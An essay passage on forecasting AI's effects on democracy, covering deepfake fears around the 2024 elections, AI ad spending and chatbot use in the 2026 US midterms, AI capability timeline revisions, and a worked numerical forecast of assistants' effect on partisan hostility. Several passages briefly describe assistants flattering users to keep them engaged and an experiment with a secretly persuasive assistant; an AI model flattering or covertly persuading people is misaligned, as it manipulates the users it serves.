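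Tetlock's later research was more encouraging. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* describes tournaments that the US intelligence community funded between 2011 and 2015, in which volunteers gave probabilities for hundreds of events, such as naval clashes in the South China Sea. Several strategies improved their accuracy. The organizers measured accuracy with Brier scores, which square the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A 90% forecast for an event that never happened scored 0.81, while a 50% forecast scored 0.25, so overconfidence worsened a forecaster's score.

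Nobody could score "social media will strengthen democracy" this way, because it has no date and no agreed measure.

### From hope to alarm about the internet

Many early forecasts about the internet predicted that it would free people from government control. In 1996 the essayist John Perry Barlow told governments they had no sovereignty online in "A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace". In 2010 the political scientist Larry Diamond called digital media "liberation technology", though he also described how governments used it for censorship and surveillance. In 2011 Wael Ghonim, whose Facebook page helped start the protests in Egypt, said that to liberate a society you only had to give it the internet.

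The Egyptian army took power in 2013. In a 2015 talk, Ghonim said he had been wrong and that social media had helped divide the protesters after first uniting them.

Simon and Altay (2025) write in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that worries about technology and elections became widespread in the West after Britain voted to leave the European Union and the United States elected Donald Trump in 2016. Opinion changed before most of the good evidence existed, since the first large experiment on quitting Facebook did not take place until 2018. The pessimists who blamed social media for polarization therefore had little more evidence than the optimists had.

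Simon and Altay see the alarm about AI as another instance of what the psychologist Amy Orben calls the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics". This pattern is a reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show that any particular warning is wrong, because a new technology could be harmful even if people panicked over several harmless ones before it.

### The warnings about 2024

Countries with nearly half the world's population held elections in 2023 and 2024, soon after ChatGPT's release. Calvet-Bademunt recounts that Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, called deepfakes of politicians "an atomic bomb" that could change voters' preferences. Others warned of a "tech-enabled Armageddon". In a large survey of AI researchers, 79% were significantly or extremely concerned about manipulation of public opinion.

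Some of what they feared did happen. Up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an imitation of Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. A fake recording of the pro-European candidate discussing election fraud spread two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, and the pro-Russian candidate won. But Slovak voters were already deeply divided and distrustful of institutions, so the recording may not have changed the result.

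Such incidents were much rarer than forecasters had expected. The table gives figures that Simon and Altay collected from other researchers, fact-checkers and Meta.

| Place | What they counted | How much involved AI |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | About 1% |
| Bangladesh | Content that fact-checkers examined | 1.9% |
| United States | Election misinformation tracked by the News Literacy Project | About 6% |
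| Meta's platforms worldwide | Fact-checked misinformation | Less than 1% |
| Britain | Viral AI disinformation and deepfakes | 16 cases |
| European Union and France | Viral AI disinformation and deepfakes | 11 cases |

Members of one expert working group all later admitted that they had expected AI to play a bigger role. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, who study technology and public policy, knew of no election anywhere that deepfakes had decided, according to *Researchers Find Some Worry, Some Hope for AI in Democracy* (Schneier on Security, 2024).

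Simon and Altay think the warnings focused on the supply of misinformation and neglected demand for it. False stories were already easy to make, and the people who consume them are mostly a small group that looks for them. A more realistic fake doesn't create a larger audience, and a photograph with a false caption often works just as well. Persuading voters is also hard with any technology. They cite an experiment in which about 1.7 million persuadable American voters were shown an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect.

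They had published a sceptical assessment in 2023, so this was a successful forecast. They are judging their own prediction, but the counts come from many independent groups.

### What the counts could miss

There is good evidence that AI did not deceive voters en masse in 2024, but the evidence against smaller or slower effects is much weaker, and Simon and Altay accept that it doesn't exclude them. They argue that polls or turnout would have shown anomalies if AI had swayed large numbers of voters. That is probably right for a swing of 5 points. But a shift of less than 1 point, like the one DellaVigna and Kaplan attributed to Fox News in 2000, can decide a close election and would have been too small for polls to detect.

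Effects can also take years to appear, as Ash and colleagues' results for Fox News suggest. Someone who judged the channel's influence from the 2000 and 2004 elections could have been wrong about its influence in the next four elections.

Counting fakes also misses cases where people dismiss real material as fake. The Atlantic Council (2024) describes a viral claim that real photographs of crowds at a Kamala Harris event were AI-generated. Months of warnings about deepfakes may have made such claims easier to believe. If so, the forecasts caused some of the harm.

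None of this means that hidden effects exist. Someone who expected visible chaos in 2024 and now expects hidden harm is making a new prediction and should say what evidence would count against it.

### The elections of 2025 and 2026

The main new evidence for 2025 comes from the persuasion experiments in Canada and Poland. But only 7% of people used generative AI for news that year, up from 5% in 2024, according to a survey that Simon and Altay cite.

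The warnings returned before the American midterms in November 2026. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic that called tests of chatbots' safeguards "ominous", because several chatbots produced realistic images of election fraud on request.

This time campaigns did use AI heavily. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, and 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republicans then lost heavily, and James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates, won a Senate seat in Texas. Javaid (2026) stated the conclusion in the headline *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*.

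The result is weak evidence for the first half of that headline. Without the ads, Republicans might have lost by more, or by less if the ads annoyed people. A party that expects to lose may also take more risks with its advertising. The experiment with 754 ads per voter is better evidence that the effect was small, although it did not test AI-generated ads.

Voters' use of chatbots is more relevant to the forecasts about assistants. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Data from Grok and ChatGPT users suggest that people mostly asked factual questions, such as when the election was, and rarely asked whom to vote for. Chatbots' answers about how, when and where to vote were right about 92% to 95% of the time, though less often in Spanish than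 in English.

The 8% probably understates exposure, because people can read an AI answer without opening a chatbot. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) describes a survey by a political consultants' foundation in which about 40% of voters had already received election details from a search engine's AI summary. Only 1% considered AI their most credible source.

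Covert influence is harder to measure. In October 2026, OpenAI said it had stopped an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets (Ahmed 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). The outlets' editors evidently missed the fakes. An operation that ran an open model on its own computers would leave no records with an AI company, so the known cases are a minimum. The publication of these stories also doesn't show that readers believed them.

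This evidence concerns votes and false information. It would not reveal whether AI had made Democrats and Republicans like each other more or less.

### Forecasts of capability can be too slow

AI systems have recently improved faster than forecasters predicted, including forecasters known for expecting rapid progress. 2024 is therefore not good evidence that forecasts about AI are generally exaggerated.

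The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses human researchers within a few years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress was at first about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and they later revised that estimate to about 75%.

The group's later forecasts erred in the other direction. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead barely changed their dates and felt "somewhat more confident" in them (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

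Three months later they made a much larger revision. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this acceleration is five months ahead of the original scenario, and call it "very unexpected". All of them now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

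The 2027 date is a forecast, but the acceleration has already happened. Others have changed their minds too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, though many sceptics remain.

Forecasting what AI models will be able to do is hard, but forecasters can test new models every few months and correct their forecasts. Forecasting social effects also requires predicting who will use the models, what for, and how politicians and other media will respond. Spending on AI-generated political ads grew more than 3,000-fold in two years, but researchers still can't say whether the ads changed any votes.

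Doubts about AI's social effects are therefore safer when they rest on how people behave than on what AI can't do. Simon and Altay argue partly from behavior: people will still have limited attention and prefer sources they trust when models improve. But in mid-2025 they also argued that persuading people with chatbots cost more than ordinary campaigning, that few people used AI for news, and that no AI company had announced plans to let political parties target its users. These three conditions could change quickly. ChatGPT was carrying ads by February 2026, about seven months after their paper appeared, though not necessarily political ones.

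## A worked forecast of AI assistants' effect on partisan hostility

Most forecasts about AI assistants and polarization give neither a number nor a date, so nobody will be able to check them in 2030. We can build a more definite forecast from survey data on usage and experiments on persuasion. The one below is only an illustration. Several of its inputs are guesses, and it is mainly useful for showing which guesses affect the result most.

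### The outcome and the counterfactual

The outcome is the average thermometer gap among American partisans at the end of 2030. The counterfactual is a United States in which companies never released AI assistants, so people took their political questions to search engines, news sites, social media and friends, or never asked them. The forecast is the actual gap minus the gap in that counterfactual, so a negative number means assistants narrowed the gap.

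The gap itself could still grow by about 2.2 points between 2026 and 2030 if it rises at the long-run American rate of 5.6 points a decade.

A simple formula for the effect is:

change in the gap = share of partisans who use assistants for politics × (effect of that use − effect of the activity it replaces) × share of the effect that persists

The subtraction matters because someone who asks Claude about tariffs might otherwise have looked them up on Google.

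### How many people use assistants for politics

Estimates of political use vary about tenfold, depending on what the surveys count. *Publishing trends for 2026* (Tobitt, 2026) gives the American figure from the Reuters Institute's annual survey of news habits. Pew Research Center asked about news in *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* and again in a broader survey, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). It asked about the midterms in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026). *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026) reports a poll of 1,892 registered voters about their plans.

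| Source | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tobitt, early 2026 | Used a chatbot for news in the past week | 6% |
| Van Green, October 2026 | Use chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Use chatbots to get news | 13% |
| *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, May 2026 | Plan to seek political information from chatbots | 15% |
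| Pew Research Center, August 2025 | Get news from chatbots, at least rarely | 25% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | Read AI summaries in search results | 60% |

The share who planned in May to ask chatbots about politics is almost twice the share who reported doing so in October. Registered voters probably care more about politics than other adults do, but people also overestimate how much they will do.

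Even the 8% includes a lot of use that seems unlikely to affect hostility. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that 40% of these people wanted information about registering or voting. The same share, about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions about how to choose a candidate. Some chatbots do recommend candidates (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

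The growth of political use is hard to predict. The share of Americans who use ChatGPT rose from 34% to 44% in a year, but weekly use of chatbots for news stayed at 6%. About seven in ten people who don't use chatbots say they are unlikely to start within a year. The low case therefore keeps usage at 8%, and the central case assumes 25%, roughly double Pew's 13%.

The high case uses 60%, which assumes that everyone who now reads AI search summaries also uses assistants for politics. That is generous, because reading a short summary is not the same as having a conversation. Google also turns off its summaries for some news searches, especially those about breaking stories, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026).

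### How large the effect is and how long it lasts

No experiment has measured how an ordinary assistant affects partisan hostility, so the estimates have to come from studies of purpose-built chatbots. The high case uses a 5.3-point reduction in the thermometer gap, the largest that Kim and colleagues found, which came from a chatbot that posed as an agreeable member of the other party. They regard their estimates of immediate effects as upper bounds on lasting change.

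The eight-week experiment with a secretly persuasive assistant is a useful guide for the low case. Everyday use moved opinions about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation did, and a tenth of 5.3 points is about 0.5 points.

The central case is a reduction of 1 point, which is a guess. The redesigned feeds that Stray and colleagues tested narrowed the gap by 1.5 points, but four of the five were built to reduce polarization. An ordinary assistant isn't built to do that, so its effect is probably smaller.

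The effect of the replaced activity is also uncertain. If assistants replace search engines, it may be close to zero, since people learn about as much from either. However, the experiments that compared them didn't measure hostility. If assistants replace Facebook, the effect could be about +0.8 points, because quitting Facebook reduced hostility by about 0.03 standard deviations. That estimate is on the high side, since someone who asks ChatGPT about a debate may still spend the evening on Facebook. The central case uses +0.2, which assumes that a quarter of political use replaces social media and the rest replaces search.

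Both kinds of replacement are plausible. Rumpf reports in *Overhyped?* that younger Americans are more likely to turn first to a search engine or social media for breaking news, and younger adults are also the most likely to ask chatbots about elections.

The last input is how much of the effect persists. Lira Luttges and colleagues found that a conversation with a chatbot playing a Republican raised Democrats' warmth towards Republicans by 9.75 points, but only about 1 point, or 11% of the effect, remained a week later. They estimated that 21% remained when they used another method, which suits data with many ratings near zero.

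People who talk to assistants about politics regularly would renew the effect before it disappeared. Suppose 21% of the effect survives each week and the effects of repeated conversations add up. Averaged over time, the share of one conversation's effect that is present is:

average share = 1 ÷ (weeks between conversations × ln(1 ÷ 0.21))

This gives 0.64 for a weekly conversation, 0.16 for one every four weeks and 0.05 for one every thirteen weeks. Nobody has tested whether the effects add up like this. They might shrink as people get used to such conversations, or grow as people come to trust the assistant more.

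### Three cases

The central calculation is:

0.25 × (−1.0 − 0.2) × 0.16 ≈ −0.05 points

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share using assistants for politics | 8% | 25% | 60% |
| Effect of use, in points | −0.5 | −1.0 | −5.3 |
| Effect of the replaced activity, in points | 0 | +0.2 | +0.8 |
| Share that persists | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Change in the thermometer gap, in points | −0.002 | −0.05 | −2.3 |
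| Time the US trend takes to add as much | About a day | About a month | About four years |

The high case is more than a thousand times the low one, so the evidence barely constrains the size of the effect. But the high case requires every input to be extreme. Six in ten partisans would have to talk politics with an assistant every week, each conversation would have to work as well as the best one in an experiment, and assistants would have to replace Facebook entirely.

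The central effect would be too small for national surveys to detect. The thermometer gap has a standard deviation of about 27 points across people, so a survey of 5,000 partisans has a margin of error of at least 0.75 points, fifteen times the effect.

In one of their studies, Lira Luttges and colleagues found that participants' warmth towards the other party rose by 4.3 points immediately after a ten-minute conversation, which they equate to reversing eight years of rising animosity. With the central values for usage and persistence, the formula converts that gain among participants into a national change of 0.17 points, which would reverse less than four months of the trend.

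### Whether assistants help or harm

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their central values. It also includes a case where a flattering assistant widens the gap by 3.1 points. Kim and colleagues found the gap was that much wider after a chatbot from the participant's own party agreed with them than after one disagreed. They didn't compare flattery with no conversation, so +3.1 is a pessimistic assumption.

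| Input changed | Values tried | Change in the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of use | −5.3 to +3.1 | −0.22 to +0.12 |
| Share that persists | 0.64 to 0.05 | −0.19 to −0.02 |
| Share using assistants for politics | 60% to 8% | −0.12 to −0.02 |
| Effect of the replaced activity | +0.8 to 0 | −0.07 to −0.04 |

The effect of use matters most, but it has the least direct evidence of any input. It determines whether using an assistant raises or lowers hostility compared with whatever people would otherwise have done. Usage and persistence affect only the size of that change.

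The direction of the effect is uncertain. The central case shows a decrease in hostility only because its main input is a guess of −1, and a guess of +0.5 would produce a tiny increase. If flattering assistants replaced search engines, and usage and persistence were at their high values, the gap would widen by 1.2 points, about as much as the trend adds in two years.

Assistants could also turn out to be better or worse than social media. The Facebook experiments suggest that replacing social media would help, but *Designed to Agree* cites a study in which conversations with AI were just over a third as likely as social platforms to make users doubt their beliefs. Assistants may help more than reading does, since Walter found that a chatbot improved some measures of affective polarization and plain text did not.

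A forecast of ideological polarization might have a different sign from this one, as Wang and colleagues reported for Reddit on weak evidence.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts only the direct effect on people who use assistants. If parties, news outlets or AI companies responded in ways that widened every partisan's gap by 0.1 points, that effect would be twice as large as the central estimate.

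The parties may be starting to divide over AI itself. Gottfried and colleagues found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lack confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, whereas two years earlier the parties did not differ meaningfully. Doubts about the government's ability to regulate AI rose by 20 points among Democrats and fell by 9 among Republicans, probably in part because Republicans had taken the White House. If AI becomes another partisan issue, it could increase hostility even among the half of adults who never use a chatbot.

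The way news outlets respond to AI assistants could affect partisan hostility more than the assistants' answers do. If people read those answers instead of visiting news sites, some outlets may depend more on loyal subscribers and give them more partisan coverage. So far chatbots pose little threat to outlets' traffic, because few people get news from them, and 42% of those who do say they always or often click through to the original source.

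American news is also changing for reasons other than AI. Reuters Institute's *United States* (2026) reports that CBS's new owner appointed the "anti-woke polemicist" Bari Weiss as the network's editor-in-chief and later agreed to buy CNN's parent company. Trust in news fell by five points in a year, to 25%. These changes would have affected partisan hostility even without AI, but they could also alter what assistants tell people, since assistants draw on news reports.

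AI companies could make their assistants flatter users more to sell advertising, or have them refuse political questions. The models will also change. Kim and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and Lira Luttges and colleagues used GPT-4o in one study and GPT-5.2-mini in another. OpenAI has since released much more capable models. AISI's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* cautions that models behave differently with each release, so even good estimates may not apply in 2030.

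Better models could change the effect on partisan hostility in either direction. The chatbots that Lira Luttges and colleagues tested expressed more extreme views than the partisans they represented, and the researchers expect chatbots that represent those views more accurately to correct misperceptions better. But a more capable model could flatter people in ways that are harder to notice.

### Why a likely-sounding story can be unlikely

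A story can be improbable even if every step in it is likely. Suppose someone predicts that assistants will reduce hostility through the five steps below. Suppose also that each step has a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones do, a figure invented for illustration.

| Step | Chance that the story has held so far |
|---|---|
| Many Americans take political questions to assistants | 70% |
| Assistants give both sides similar, accurate answers | 49% |
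| People accept answers that contradict their party | 34% |
| Agreeing on facts makes them warmer towards opponents | 24% |
| Parties and news outlets don't cancel out the effect | 17% |

If each of the five steps has a 70% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has about a 17% chance (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17), even if the steps aren't independent. For the whole story to have a 50% chance, each step would need a probability of about 87%.

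But 17% is not the probability that assistants reduce hostility, because they could do so in other ways. They might help people write more politely to each other, play the part of a political opponent, or simply take time away from hostile posts. If there is a 30% chance that one of these works when the original story fails, the total is:

0.17 + 0.83 × 0.30 ≈ 0.42

Assistants are then two and a half times as likely to reduce hostility as they are to reduce it through the steps in the original explanation. Refuting one of those steps therefore doesn't show that assistants won't reduce hostility. If they do reduce it, that won't prove the original explanation right.

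If the pessimists' story also has five steps with a 70% chance each, it too has a 17% chance. Assistants can't both narrow and widen the average gap, so the chance that neither story holds in full would be about 66%.

### What should change the forecast

The most useful evidence would come from an experiment that randomly assigned people to use an ordinary assistant for several months and then measured their hostility. *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, a proposal for a long-running field experiment, predicts that AI use should increase polarization if flattery has a stronger effect than moderation, especially among frequent users and people whose politics the model can easily infer. It predicts that people should become less hostile if moderation has the stronger effect.

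Such an experiment could test the high case, in which the gap narrows by an average of 3.9 points per user. Fewer than 1,000 people per group would usually be enough to detect that change. In the central case, the effect is only 0.19 points per user, and a simple comparison would need about 300,000 people per group to detect it. A realistic experiment could therefore rule out large effects without showing whether assistants narrow or widen the gap.

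These observations should also change the forecast:

| Observation | How the forecast should change |
|---|---|
| Weekly use of chatbots for news in the US doubles from 6% | A larger effect, with the same sign |
| Repeated conversations with assistants have lasting effects on hostility | A larger effect, in the direction those experiments find |
| Audits find that assistants give Democrats and Republicans increasingly similar answers | Towards a narrower gap |
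| Democrats and Republicans move to different assistants with opposing views | Towards a wider gap |
| Companies make assistants more flattering to keep people talking | Towards a wider gap |
| People who start using assistants for politics spend less time on hostile social media | Towards a narrower gap |
| The parties divide further over AI itself | Towards a wider gap, even if usage stays the same |

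A rise or fall in the national thermometer gap should hardly change the forecast of assistants' effect, because the long-run trend alone would add about 2.2 points to the gap by 2030, more than forty times the central estimate of that effect.
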